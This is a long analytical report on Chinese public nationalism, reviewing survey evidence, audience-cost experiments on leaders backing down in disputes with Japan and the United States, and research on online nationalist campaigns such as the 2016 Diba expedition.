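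The share of respondents with strongly negative feelings towards either Japan or the United States changed little after 2000, despite the 2001 EP-3 collision and the 2012 island crisis. The people who marched against Japan in 2012 may have already disliked it, or their anger may have passed quickly.

Johnston concludes that the claim of rising popular nationalism is inaccurate. He suggests looking instead at elite opinion, the preferences of top leaders, the interests of government agencies, and the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures alarm the other. His point about agencies fits Shirk's later account, in which they exaggerated threats to win money and power.

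His data are still consistent with one version of the constraint view. Weibo launched in 2009 and soon gave nationalists a much larger audience. If leaders judge the public mood by what they read online, as Stevens argues, they may have felt more pressure even though the average Beijing resident had become less nationalistic.

### Patriotism, nationalism and hawkishness

Psychologists often use "patriotism" for attachment to one's country and "nationalism" for the belief that it is superior to others. Sinkkonen (2013), in *Nationalism, Patriotism and Foreign Policy Attitudes among Chinese University Students*, tested this distinction on 1,346 students in Beijing in 2007 and found that it held in China too. Nationalism was more strongly linked than patriotism to views on foreign policy. More nationalistic students were less keen on international cooperation and more likely to want protection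 from foreign trade.

This makes Johnston's result less clear-cut. Preferring Chinese citizenship is closer to patriotism, while thinking China is better than most countries is closer to nationalism, and strong agreement with the latter view rose slightly. ChinaFile points out that incomes and infrastructure in Beijing improved a great deal over those years, and people who think China has become a better place to live do not necessarily want it to seize territory.

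The statement about supporting the government even when it is wrong poses a different problem, because people who agree with it should be willing to accept a compromise with Japan that they dislike. If fewer people now agree with it, the public may be less nationalistic by Johnston's measure but also less forgiving of its leaders.

In *Beyond Nationalism*, Green-Riley put the same three statements to 989 people in an online pilot survey in 2024 and combined their answers into an index. The index predicted hawkish views less well than a measure of authoritarianism, meaning a preference for tradition, obedience and deference to the majority. Johnston's questions may therefore miss part of what makes people want a tough foreign policy.

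Weiss (2019), in *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?*, used five surveys of citizens, internet users and elites to measure more directly what people want the government to do. She found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish. Internet users and elites were even more likely to want the government to spend more on military strength and rely on it more. Younger people may have been more hawkish than their elders, though perhaps no more nationalistic in identity.

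Weiss's and Johnston's findings are compatible, because she measured how hawkish people were and he measured whether nationalism was increasing. A public can be hawkish for twenty years without becoming more so. The level matters more than the trend to an official who wants to know whether Xi could defend a compromise today, but the trend matters more in explaining why China became tougher after 2008.

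### Decline since 2018?

Johnston's data end in 2015 and cover one city. In *Declining Chinese Nationalism* (2024), Kerry Liu, an independent scholar in Australia, tried to fill both gaps with monthly figures for searches on Baidu, China's largest search engine, from January 2011 to December 2023. The main search terms were "Chinese dream", Xi's slogan for national revival, and "China's rise". He argues that people are franker when they search than when they post, because censors interfere less with searches.

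Liu separated the long-term trend from short bursts of interest using a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics that fits a smooth curve to the monthly figures. The trend in searches for "China's rise" had been falling since early 2016, and the trend in searches for "Chinese dream" since early 2018. He infers that any later upsurges in nationalism had short-term causes.

Liu's search terms are a weak measure of nationalism. "Chinese dream" is a party slogan, and a convinced nationalist has no need to look it up. Searches for it tend to peak around May and October, when Labour Day and National Day bring speeches and official coverage. Liu's figures may therefore mainly reflect how hard the party was promoting the phrase. He accepts this explanation for a third term, "great rejuvenation", for which searches rose until 2022 and peaked on the party's centenary in July 2021. But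 it applies equally to "Chinese dream", and he treats the decline in searches for that slogan as a decline in nationalism.

Liu also examined worldwide Google searches for "China nationalism", which measure foreign interest in the subject. These fell from January 2018 to June 2020, but from late 2020 they were higher than the Baidu figures. He thinks that foreigners, who could hardly visit China during the pandemic, came to overestimate how nationalistic it was. That may be true, but his inference assumes that the Baidu figures are a good measure of nationalism.

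Opinion surveys give a different picture of the 2010s. *Are Chinese Youth Becoming More Nationalistic?* (Shan 2024) examined several survey waves and found that national pride had grown, while fewer people of all ages saw the United States as a model for China. Like Johnston, Shan found the young less nationalistic than their elders. The young were also more opposed to using force against Taiwan, which is in tension with Weiss's suggestion that they may be more hawkish. Perhaps they want a strong military but are less willing to see it used against Taiwan.

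### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

Recent surveys consistently show that Chinese people dislike Japan most and have cool feelings towards the United States, but the results differ on whether those feelings are improving.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has published a survey every year since 2023. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports that the average rating of the United States rose from 1.85 out of 5 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025. Japan came last in all three years. The 2025 survey questioned 2,000 people online in July and September. It added neutral and "don't know" answers to some questions, so CISS had to adjust the older figures to make them comparable.

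The same respondents took a hard line on policy, so people can evidently warm a little towards a country without wanting their government to give way to it. About 85 per cent supported retaliation against American tariffs, most often to protect national dignity. Three-quarters thought China could set up military bases abroad when necessary, even if this meant greater losses of people and property.

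China Pulse, a survey by the Carter Center and Emory University, instead found a slight cooling toward the United States. Its respondents rate countries from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Yu (余) reports in *美民調：美干涉台灣被中國人視為最大威脅* that the United States scored 33.2 in late 2025 and 31.6 in April to June 2026. Japan scored 19 and Russia 58.7. The CISS figures end before the China Pulse figures begin, so both could be right.

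Opinion on Taiwan has changed much more. The surveys asked whether people agreed that force should not be used under any circumstances to settle the issue. The Carter Center (2025) reported that 55 per cent agreed in 2024. In *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) found that agreement fell from 51 per cent in July and August 2025 to 38 per cent between late October and the new year, while disagreement rose from 29 per cent to at least 45 per cent.

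This is the strongest recent evidence that the public is growing more hawkish, but it has two weaknesses. The summer 2025 survey was a pilot with 1,428 respondents. The later one overlapped with the quarrel over Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan, so respondents may have been angrier than usual. The wording also changed slightly, to mention the option of neither agreeing nor disagreeing. But that should have reduced both agreement and disagreement, so it cannot easily explain why disagreement rose so much.

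People can also refuse to rule out force without wanting a war. In the later survey, only 32 per cent would support a full-scale attack even if Taiwan formally declared independence, while 81 per cent would support limited operations against its offshore islands. Half thought force would only make the Taiwan issue worse. Average feelings towards Taiwan warmed slightly, from 57 to 62 out of 100.

An earlier study, *Assessing public support for (non)peaceful unification with Taiwan* (Liu and Li, 2024), found that 55 per cent backed unification by force. Its respondents judged a range of policies towards Taiwan, whereas the 32 per cent figure concerns the response to a declaration of independence. Because the questions differed, the gap between the figures probably does not reflect a collapse in support for war.

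The CISS survey also shows how easily such figures can move. Before rating the United States out of 100, some respondents read a news report about trade with it. The average rating was 40.67 among those who read nothing, 35.27 among those who read a negative report and 48.05 among those who read a positive one. A change from one year to the next may therefore reflect little more than the news in the month of the survey, and state media could fairly easily produce such a change.

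### Who answers, and how honestly

Because Beijing is richer and better educated than most of China, Johnston compared his results with a 2008 national survey that used similar methods. The two were almost identical. This is good evidence that Beijing was typical in 2008, but it doesn't show that the rest of the country followed the same path over the next seven years.

Online surveys have a similar problem. Green-Riley's respondents were younger, more urban, better educated and wealthier than the population. China Pulse matches its sample to the population by age, sex and region, but people who join a survey company's panel may still be unusual in other ways.

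The direction of the resulting error depends on the question. In China Pulse, 46 per cent of people who had left education after junior high school ruled out force against Taiwan, compared with 34 per cent of those with a college education. A sample with too many graduates would make China look more warlike than it is. In the CISS survey, residents of the largest cities felt warmest towards foreign countries, so a sample with too many of these residents would make China look friendlier than it is.

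Respondents may also hide what they think. Green-Riley left questions about obeying the government out of her authoritarianism scale because people might exaggerate their agreement for fear of repercussions. Pollsters avoid some subjects too. A 2025 poll by the Chicago Council and the Carter Center did not ask about using force against Taiwan because of "polling sensitivities", according to Brookings' *Chinese citizens’ affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-Strait conflict*.

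Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide. Respondents in one group see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, although nobody has had to admit it.

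Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published such an experiment in 2024. More than 90 per cent of their respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list method put support at 50 to 70 per cent. Nobody seems to have run the same test on Johnston's statements. If people exaggerate their patriotism as much as their support for the party, China is much less nationalistic than surveys suggest.

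If people exaggerate by about the same amount each year, the exaggeration affects the measured level of nationalism more than the trend. People probably became more afraid to speak openly after Xi took power in 2012, which should have led more of them to give the patriotic answer. Strong agreement in Beijing fell anyway, so dishonest answers are unlikely to explain the fall.

People may also hide a kind of nationalism that matters to diplomats. Someone who thinks Xi is too soft on Japan has reason not to say so in a survey. None of these surveys can measure how many people conceal such views, and those people are the most likely to object to a compromise.

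### The Xi years

No survey has asked a national sample the same questions about nationalism throughout Xi's time in power. Johnston's survey covers only the first three years of that period, in one city, and the CISS and China Pulse series began more than a decade after Xi took over.

The evidence is fairly strong that rising nationalism did not cause the harder policy in those first three years. Evidence for the period since 2015 is too limited to rule out a rise in nationalism. National pride probably grew during the 2010s, but Xi was also promoting patriotism more heavily by then, so the public may have been following him.

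The 2026 survey is a small test of whether cool public feeling prevents friendlier diplomacy. Its fieldwork overlapped with Trump's visit to China that May. Yu notes that relations between the governments had already improved and suggests that public feeling lags behind. If so, Xi improved relations without waiting for public feeling to warm.

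## Whether citizens punish leaders who back down

Surveys suggest that Chinese people are fairly hawkish, but people who want a tough policy may still forgive a government that settles for less. Political scientists test this with survey experiments in which they describe a crisis to several groups, give each group a different ending and compare how the groups rate their government. Past crises are poor evidence because leaders who expect punishment for backing down try not to make threats they may have to abandon.

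### How the experiments work

Many of these studies adapt a scenario from a 2007 study of Americans by the political scientist Michael Tomz. Everyone reads that one country has invaded its neighbour, followed by one of several endings assigned at random. Some people read that their own government stayed out of the conflict, while others read that it threatened to drive the invader out and then did nothing. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and temperament, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the ending.

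Researchers calculate the audience cost as the difference in disapproval between two groups. Suppose 500 people read that the government stayed out, and 150 of them (30 per cent) disapprove. Another 500 read that it made a threat and backed down, and 210 (42 per cent) disapprove. The audience cost is then 12 percentage points. The government leaves the invader alone in both versions, so the 60 extra disapprovers are reacting to the abandoned threat. The margin of error is about 6 points either way with groups of this size, and about 9 with groups of 200.

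The 60 extra disapprovers may have different complaints. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, note that this comparison mixes several kinds of audience cost. Some people object that the leader broke their word, some object that the government made a threat at all, and some conclude that their leader is incompetent.

An audience cost also doesn't show that a leader would rather fight than back down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, argue that researchers must compare the political cost of backing down with that of war. Suppose 45 per cent of people would disapprove if the government carried out its threat, compared with 42 per cent if it backed down. A leader who had already made the threat would face less disapproval by backing down, even though the 12-point cost had given him a reason not to make the threat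 in the first place.

### What a broken threat costs in China

Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, presented Tomz's scenario to 3,261 Chinese adults in February and October 2014. Some read that China stayed out, while the rest read that it took one of four steps and then backed down. The table shows how much more respondents disapproved of backing down than of staying out, in percentage points, alongside Tomz's American results.

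| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Made a show of force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without losing soldiers | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 | 32 |

Chinese respondents punished an empty threat, but less than Americans did, and the gap was widest after the government had used force. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public partly rewards a government for showing strength, even if it then backs down. After a verbal threat, most of the extra disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. Approval in China fell by about 4 points, which could be chance, compared with 12 points in the United States.

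These estimates are rough. The penalty for backing down from a verbal threat was 5.6 points in February, when each group had about 200 people, and 14 points in October, when the groups were twice as large and the researchers used a simpler answer scale. The February figure alone is too small to distinguish from zero.

The penalty for backing down also varied with what respondents read about China's interests. Averaged over the four steps, it was 12 points when the invasion did not affect China and 6.6 points when it did. This may be because the penalty is measured against staying out, which was probably less popular when China had something to lose. If so, people may punish leaders relatively little for a failed threat in the disputes they care about most, because doing nothing would have angered them too.

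The penalty for backing down was 14 points among people aged 30 and over, but only about 5 among younger people. Li and Chen take this as a sign that patriotic education has made the young less critical of the government. It is more surprising that the penalty was smaller among party members (6 points) than among everyone else (11 points), because some scholars expect party insiders to be the ones who hold a single-party government to its word.

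The scenario fit China poorly because the country officially opposes intervening in other countries, so in May 2015 Li and Chen tested a more realistic one on another 2,114 people. In it, the United Nations was sending peacekeepers to a war zone, and China either stayed out, promised troops and sent them, promised troops but never sent them, or sent troops but withdrew them midway. The mission failed in every version.

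Compared with when China stayed out, disapproval was 7 points higher when it promised troops but never sent them and 10 points higher when it sent them and then withdrew them. Disapproval did not rise when China kept its promise, so people were objecting to the broken promise rather than the promise itself. Governments therefore seem to face audience costs for abandoning cooperative commitments as well as threats.

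Among people who disapproved of the broken promise, 62 per cent said it would damage China's international reputation or credibility. Another 19 per cent mentioned China's security and economic interests, and 13 per cent thought China had a duty to take part. People may give a respectable reason for a reaction they had not thought about. But if most of them care about China keeping its promises, a government that made no promise has less to fear from compromise.

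Outsiders may expect a larger penalty than this. In October 2025 Takei and colleagues asked 1,404 Americans how people in a fictional country would judge a leader who threatened an American base and then did nothing. The respondents expected approval to fall by 27 points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference too small to be meaningful. The scenario differs too much from Li and Chen's for an exact comparison, but an American negotiator who shares this expectation will probably overestimate how much a threat commits Beijing to act.

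### Explicit threats and bluster

Whether citizens punish leaders who back down depends a good deal on how the threat was worded. Weiss and Dafoe ran two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding respondents of selected recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster even though it came to nothing.

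A leader can therefore avoid most of the public punishment for backing down by choosing his words carefully. This makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders constrain themselves by talking tough, since they can please the public without committing themselves to anything. They have the most reason to avoid explicit threats, which would commit them to act.

Weiss and Dafoe also tested messages that might make restraint more acceptable. Approval rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, as in the familiar argument that time is on China's side. It also rose when the government emphasised the injustices foreign powers had inflicted on China.

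The second result fits poorly with the view that memories of humiliation trap the party. Officials who invoked those injustices gained approval, perhaps because people felt that the government shared their grievance. Frances Yaping Wang's theory of pacification campaigns depends on a similar reaction. But reminding people of past humiliations may also lead them to expect more of officials in the next dispute, and a survey that measures approval only once cannot detect this.

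### Ways to make a retreat acceptable

In 2015 Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) compares approval of a plain retreat with approval of five other versions. Approval was higher when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cited the harm that war would do to China's development, or accepted UN mediation. Approval was lower, especially among nationalists and hawks, when he backed down in the face of American military threats.

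Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) studied the other side of the same rivalry in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, using experiments in Japan based on its real dispute with China. They found that a leader who backed down could reduce both the loss of support at home and the damage his own public saw to the country's reputation, but the same methods generally did not repair its reputation abroad.

In *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao (2025) tested a harsher scenario on 1,905 Japanese voters. In it, China seized part of the disputed islands, and the Japanese government took a tough stance before backing down. The table combines these results with those from the Chinese experiments.

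| What the leader says or does | Effect on approval in China | Effect on approval in Japan after losing territory |
|---|---|---|
| Promises success later | Rises | Not tested |
| Recalls past injustice by foreigners | Rises | Not tested |
| Uses economic sanctions instead of force | Rises | Not tested |
| Appeals to a peaceful national identity | Rises | Not tested |
| Cites the economic cost of conflict | Rises | No clear effect |
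| Turns to the United Nations | Rises | Rises, among the largest effects |
| Goes to an international court | Not tested | Rises, among the largest effects |
| Cites likely casualties | Not tested | Rises by 17 points |
| Backs down under a military threat | Falls (American threat) | Rises by 15 points (Chinese threat) |

Some of these methods would be more useful to Beijing than others. Appealing to peace or development requires only a speech. Sanctions would let the government keep punishing Japan, so the public may not have seen that version as much of a retreat. UN mediation would be harder for Beijing to accept, because it refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration.

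In the Japanese experiment, people on average still disapproved slightly of a retreat when the government gave a reason for it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating was −0.17 when the government cited the threat of war and −0.07 when it cited casualties, compared with −0.52 when it gave no reason.

The economic argument failed in Japan, which suggests that excuses may work less well once a country has lost territory. Cao did not include a group that read about a milder crisis, so this comparison relies on other studies. But the Chinese experiments did not test such a loss, so Chinese leaders should not assume that the same messages would calm people after one.

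The two countries differ most in how people react to a foreign threat. A Chinese threat of war helped excuse a Japanese retreat, while an American threat made a Chinese retreat less acceptable. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, also found that a counterthreat from the opponent, reassurance, or an appeal to shared norms can reduce public disapproval of a leader who backs down. Japan's postwar pacifism may explain part of the difference. The threat in the Chinese experiment also came from an outside power siding with Japan, so it may have felt more like bullying.

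This difference matters because Quek and Johnston draw a lesson for Washington from the Chinese result. If public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American military pressure may make it harder for them to back down. That lesson is reasonable for public threats in a dispute over islands, but it is less clear that it applies to tariffs, export controls or private threats.

All these methods also weaken Weiss's argument that protests make it hard for Beijing to back down. If officials can use a well-chosen explanation to limit the damage after a concession, a foreign government has less reason to believe they can't make one.

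### Trade, technology and arms control

None of these experiments tests a concession on technology or arms control; the closest ones concern trade. The University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK* summarises an experiment that Quek and John Koo ran in China during the trade war with the United States and published in 2024. They found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting the outcome as a win.

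Washington, however, would also want to claim victory. When respondents read that it was doing so, this could undermine the Chinese government's efforts to calm the dispute, even if the Americans were the ones backing down. A deal that either government could sell at home if it alone claimed victory may therefore become harder to sell when both do. Negotiators could try to agree on what each side will say in public, though an American president has little control over what Congress says.

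Quek and Samuel Chan tested the arguments Beijing uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. These arguments made Chinese respondents more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when respondents did not come to like the rival any better. The arguments worked less well on highly patriotic people, unless the government was obviously trying to persuade them. Perhaps strong patriots follow the party's lead once they recognise it.

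Arms control raises another problem, because each side tends to see its own weapons as defensive and the other's as a threat. Quek and Mark Bell examined this in parallel experiments in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They reminded people of reasons to worry less, such as trade ties, nuclear weapons and the other side's own fear, but this did little to reduce the sense of threat. A government seeking public support for limits on a weapon would probably need a better argument than the other side's good intentions.

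But agreeing to limit a weapon or technology need not involve backing down. If Beijing never publicly vowed to build something, agreeing not to build it breaks no promise. Citizens may be more likely to punish the government later, if it signs an agreement and then abandons it. Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu found that some excuses that soften anger over a broken threat do not work when a democratic leader breaks a formal alliance. Nobody knows whether Chinese citizens would be as strict about a technology agreement, and many might be pleased to see their government leave one they had disliked.

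Research on broken promises of restraint is also unsettled. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) reports that people in two American experiments punished a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but that an attempt to replicate one of the experiments failed. *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, by Han and Fu, describes an eight-condition experiment on such promises in China. Han and Fu expect people to punish both empty threats and unexpected escalation, and test whether officials can excuse escalation by blaming foreign interference or a betrayal of trust.

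### From disapproval to political danger

A Chinese leader has little reason to fear a 12-point rise in disapproval unless unhappy people act on it. In 2015, Li and Chen asked 2,063 respondents what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. Forty per cent said they would do nothing, and another 15 per cent expressed support for the government. About 17 per cent would complain on social media, 14 per cent would talk to friends and 11 per cent would complain to the government.

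Only 2 per cent said they would protest, rising to 4 per cent among those who had disapproved of China's conduct in the peacekeeping scenario. Even these numbers may be too high, because the Chinese phrase that Li and Chen translate as "protest" literally means to lodge a protest, which someone could do by letter.

But a small share of a large population can still form a large crowd. Among a million adults, a 12-point rise in disapproval means 120,000 more unhappy people. If 4 per cent of them marched, the crowd would number 4,800. Far fewer people would march than say in a survey that they would, and the police would stop many of them. Still, a leader who worries about unrest will pay more attention to the angriest few per cent than to average opinion.

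Those people are also the hardest to win over. Nationalists and hawks reacted worst to a retreat under American threats, and strong patriots were less open to official persuasion. A message could therefore raise average approval without making the people most likely to protest any less angry. Researchers would need to survey activists to test this properly, because ordinary samples include very few of them.

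Public anger could also threaten a leader even if no crowd gathers. Davies, Edney and Wang note in *Modelling Chinese Youth Support for Military Intervention in the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands* (2022) that rivals within the system could use nationalist feeling against him. Public disappointment would only have to be strong enough to make a rival's criticism look justified.

Nobody can survey the few hundred senior figures who choose China's leaders, so Li and Chen used party members with degrees as the closest substitute. Half of them said they would act on their dissatisfaction, compared with about 40 per cent of people with neither a degree nor party membership. But "acting" included complaining to friends, and ordinary party members with degrees are very different from members of the Central Committee.

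Respondents may also have hidden their disapproval, and Weiss and Dafoe considered whether this had weakened their results. If one critic in ten stayed silent in each group of the earlier example, disapproval would be 27 and 37.8 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 10.8. It would shrink further if people were more afraid to criticise a government that had just embarrassed itself by backing down. In Li and Chen's 2014 surveys, 41 per cent of respondents disapproved of what the government did, so many people were willing to criticise it, at least over an imaginary crisis.

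The experiments probably make official messages look more effective than they would be in a real dispute. Respondents read one explanation and answer a few minutes later, without seeing anyone on Weibo call it a sell-out. Nor have they spent the previous month hearing the opposite from state media. *Twisted Tongue*, an article on the reversal of China's Covid policy in December 2022, argues that persuasive propaganda may lose its force when policy changes, because it contradicts what the government said before. Beijing would face the same difficulty if it stirred up anger over a dispute and then tried to settle it.

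Most of the Chinese evidence on backing down also dates from 2014 and 2015, when China's armed forces were weaker. Davies and colleagues found that Chinese students who believed China would defeat Japan were more likely to support sending naval forces to the disputed islands. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports that the invasion made Chinese respondents more willing to use force, partly by making them more optimistic about military success. If people now expect China to win, officials will find it harder to justify a compromise by arguing that war would have been too damaging.

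## Who the online nationalists are

Ordinary surveys reach few of the people who post angrily about foreign affairs, so researchers have had to study them online. Tsai Ping-chung (2022), in *Cyber-Nationalism and Patriotism Actions in Contemporary China*, collected 313 online patriotic campaigns by Chinese users between 2015 and 2020. That is about one a week, counting only those that reached the news.

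### The little pink label

These users are usually called "little pink" (*xiao fenhong*). The name comes from Jinjiang Literature City, a fiction website with a pink background whose readers are mostly young women. In 2008 "Little Pink" meant the site's forum, and a user who had not logged in might say that she "didn't go on Little Pink yesterday", according to the media scholar Fang Kecheng's essay in The China Project, *China's 'Little Pink' are not who you think*.

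A few Jinjiang users were nationalists and had their own section of the site. A moderator who disliked their politics renumbered it 250, which is slang for "idiot", and in about 2011 the nationalists left to found a forum called Fengyi. In 2015 they quarrelled with a liberal blogger, who mocked their looks and called them little pinks. Six months later, mainland users flooded Taiwanese Facebook pages in what became known as the Diba expedition. Journalists adopted the label and reported that young women who read love stories about men had turned into fierce patriots.

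Fang and Repnikova (2018), in *Demystifying “Little Pink”*, found no support for the claim that the expedition's participants were mostly women. Of 100 participants sampled at random, 64 were men, and Jinjiang's users had not discussed the expedition at all. Commentators had also described the participants as poor and badly educated, but quite a few had studied abroad. Fang and Repnikova conclude that the label was an invention that liberals used to dismiss nationalists as silly girls. State media then adopted it as a compliment, and the *Global Times* called the little pinks "our daughters, our sisters".

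A sample of 100 is small, but with a margin of error of about 9 points, chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a female majority. A bigger problem is that some participants borrowed Facebook accounts, so a profile may not describe the person posting. Shan and Chen (2021), in *The Little Pinks*, also give the Jinjiang nationalists a larger role, describing them as the core of a group that spread to other sites and attracted patriots of both sexes.

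The stereotype later became more accurate. During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, female fans of pop stars joined the campaigns in large numbers. *Introduction: New Chinese Online Nationalism* describes fieldwork in which most accounts in the fans' chat groups identified themselves as female.

People now call almost any young patriot online a "little pink", and some proudly call themselves one. The Communist Youth League, the party's organisation for young people, has stretched the term to cover everyone born since 1980. That is wishful thinking, because younger people were less nationalistic than their elders in both Johnston's Beijing data and the 2015 Asian Barometer survey.

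### The Diba expedition

Diba ("Emperor's Bar") is a forum on the website Baidu Tieba. Its name refers to a mediocre footballer whom members sarcastically called the Great Emperor. The forum had more than 20 million registered users and was known mainly for jokes, but its members also had long experience attacking other fan clubs. Sixth Tone's *Keyboard Crusaders Train Sights on Broader Issues* describes how they crashed the forum of Li Yuchun, the winner of a 2005 television singing contest, by filling it with thousands of junk posts.

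In January 2016 Taiwan elected Tsai Ing-wen, whose party favours independence. Mainland users were already angry with Chou Tzu-yu, a Taiwanese singer who had held Taiwan's flag on South Korean television. Diba's organisers announced that they would flood Facebook at 7 p.m. on 20 January. Participants were to spend the first half-hour on the pages of Taiwanese news organisations, then move on to Tsai's. Within a day her page had over 70,000 new comments.

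Shan and Chen reconstruct how the organisers did this. They recruited people on Chinese social media, showed them how to get round the state's block on Facebook, and sorted them into chat groups with separate jobs:

- **Posting:** People with Facebook accounts, many of them students abroad, pasted in prepared comments and pictures.
- **Supply:** Other teams recruited participants, researched Taiwanese news, made memes and translated them into languages including English, Japanese and Thai.
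- **Ranking:** One team "liked" friendly comments so that Facebook would show them first, and reported pro-independence comments as abusive so that Facebook would remove them.
- **Discipline:** Monitors expelled anyone who broke the rules.

The rules banned swearing, false information, insults, erotic pictures and photographs of political leaders. Participants were to oppose supporters of independence, befriend all other Taiwanese, and act only on command. The mass reporting gave the mainlanders an advantage because many of them were using throwaway accounts, while a Taiwanese user who lost an account lost years of photographs and contacts.

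Many of the posts showed mainland food and scenery, and organisers told interviewers that they wanted to appear civilised. But their slogan promised to spare no lives. For *Internet Memes and Cyber Nationalism in China* (2024), Zhe Liu collected 11,386 memes from this expedition and later ones against Hong Kong and Sweden. He found them inventive and often playful, but also meant to intimidate.

There is no good evidence that an official body planned the 2016 expedition. During it, the authorities watched the participants, deleted some of their posts and shut down their live broadcasts. Yet the organisers had announced the time in advance and were openly teaching people to evade the firewall, so the authorities could presumably have stopped them. Afterwards the Youth League praised the participants, and the *Global Times* and *People's Daily* ran sympathetic articles. A year later Zhao Feng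 described the campaign as spontaneous in *People's Tribune*, a party magazine. His article's title said that nationalism needed "rational guidance and restraint".

Most of what we know about how the expedition was organised comes from participants, who would have had little reason to mention any contact with officials. The main academic work on the expedition, *From Cyber-Nationalism to Fandom Nationalism* (2019), edited by Liu Hailong, does not settle whether they had any. Zheng (2020), reviewing the book, complains that it covers too little of what the authorities did.

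### Loving the nation like an idol

Liu Hailong's volume treats the expedition as an example of fandom nationalism, in which people support their country the way fans support a pop star. In one chapter, Jing Wu and colleagues argue that young women had learned public relations, marketing and even rumour-spreading by promoting their idols, and could use the same skills for China.

By 2019, fans were imagining China as a male star called "Brother Ah-zhong" and defending him against the Hong Kong protesters with coordinated posts and hashtags. A study by Ng, which Zhe Liu summarises, examined the Facebook comments from one round of that campaign and concluded that people, not bots, had coordinated them.

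Fans may put their country before a star they follow. In 2020, Chinese fans of the Thai actor Bright joined an online attack over tweets they took as insults to China. In The Diplomat's view (2020), they were genuinely offended and nobody had paid them.

Fans may also have commercial motives. *Politicizing for the idol* (2022), a study of fan activity during the pandemic, found that fans gave their idols a nationalist image as well as a positive one. A patriotic post may therefore partly be an advertisement for a singer. Wang, Huang and Booth (2026) add in *Participatory Censorship and Performative Patriotism in East Asia* that fandom nationalism includes hatred of enemies as well as devotion, which fits Diba's history of raids on rival fan clubs.

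Cai Yue of Kobe University noted in 2025 that scholars had not agreed on a definition of the concept. A definition that covers every patriotic meme explains little. The concept is most useful for explaining how thousands of strangers with no formal organisation could act together at an hour's notice.

### The Youth League, the Global Times and paid commentators

The Youth League was once a route to high office and a power base for Hu Jintao. Xi cut its budget and restricted its work, so it looked for a new role leading young people's opinion online. By May 2021 its central Weibo account had over 15 million followers. The League learned the slang of the little pinks and worked with young rappers on a song about the South China Sea.

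In July 2016 the League criticised the actress and director Zhao Wei for casting Leon Dai, a Taiwanese actor who it said supported independence, in a film. Ten days later she apologised and promised to cut him from the film, which she had already finished shooting. Shan and Chen say that the League's posts set off the uproar, but Zhao Feng traces it to Zhao Wei's announcement of the film in April, so the League may have joined a quarrel that users had started. While the League was criticising Zhao Wei, a WeChat account run by *People's Daily*, another party body, criticised the nationalists' conspiracy theories.

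Even the *Global Times* can be milder than its readers. *Borders of belonging* (2024) compared the newspaper's articles about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, with readers' comments on them. The articles stressed cooperation, while the comments were more fearful, angry and hostile to the West. The study relied partly on a dictionary that assigns emotions to words, which will miss sarcasm. The *Global Times* may sound friendlier on this subject than on Taiwan or Japan, because the programme needs foreign partners.

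State-paid commentators probably write little of the nationalist abuse online. In 2017 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of the posts they found were cheerful distractions about China and its heroes, and hardly any taunted foreign countries. One district's emails may not represent the whole country, but they don't support the common assumption that angry Chinese nationalists online are government employees.

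### Why outrage pays

Private accounts have a different, financial reason to post. Platforms earn money from advertising, so their algorithms promote whatever keeps people watching and commenting, whether the comments are angry or friendly. The writer or video-maker can then earn a share of the advertising revenue, tips from readers, or commission on goods sold during a livestream.

Censorship makes nationalism a particularly good subject for this business because nationalist posts can attract controversy without much risk of removal. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two posts would each earn 2,000 yuan if left online. Censors have an 80 per cent chance of removing the one about local corruption before it earns anything, and a 10 per cent chance of removing the one about Japan. The first is worth 400 yuan on average and the second 1,800. Yang (2025), in *Conflicting Media Events and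 Digital Nationalism in Non-Everyday Moments*, found that Weibo's design shaped which hashtags spread during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and how people argued under them.

Some of these posts harm Chinese diplomacy. In April 2020 Kazakhstan summoned the Chinese ambassador over an online article, published by a private company, which claimed that the country was eager to return to China. Similar articles about other neighbours, written largely to a template, had appeared on WeChat, which removed more than 200 of them and closed over 150 accounts. Beijing had nothing to gain from annoying Kazakhstan, and the writers seem to have just wanted clicks.

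The best-known nationalist commentators can make a good living. In March 2025 the Beijing tax authorities ordered Sima Nan, a blogger famous for attacking the United States, to pay about 9 million yuan in back taxes, late fees and fines. The size of the bill shows that he had a substantial income, though not how much of it came from nationalist commentary.

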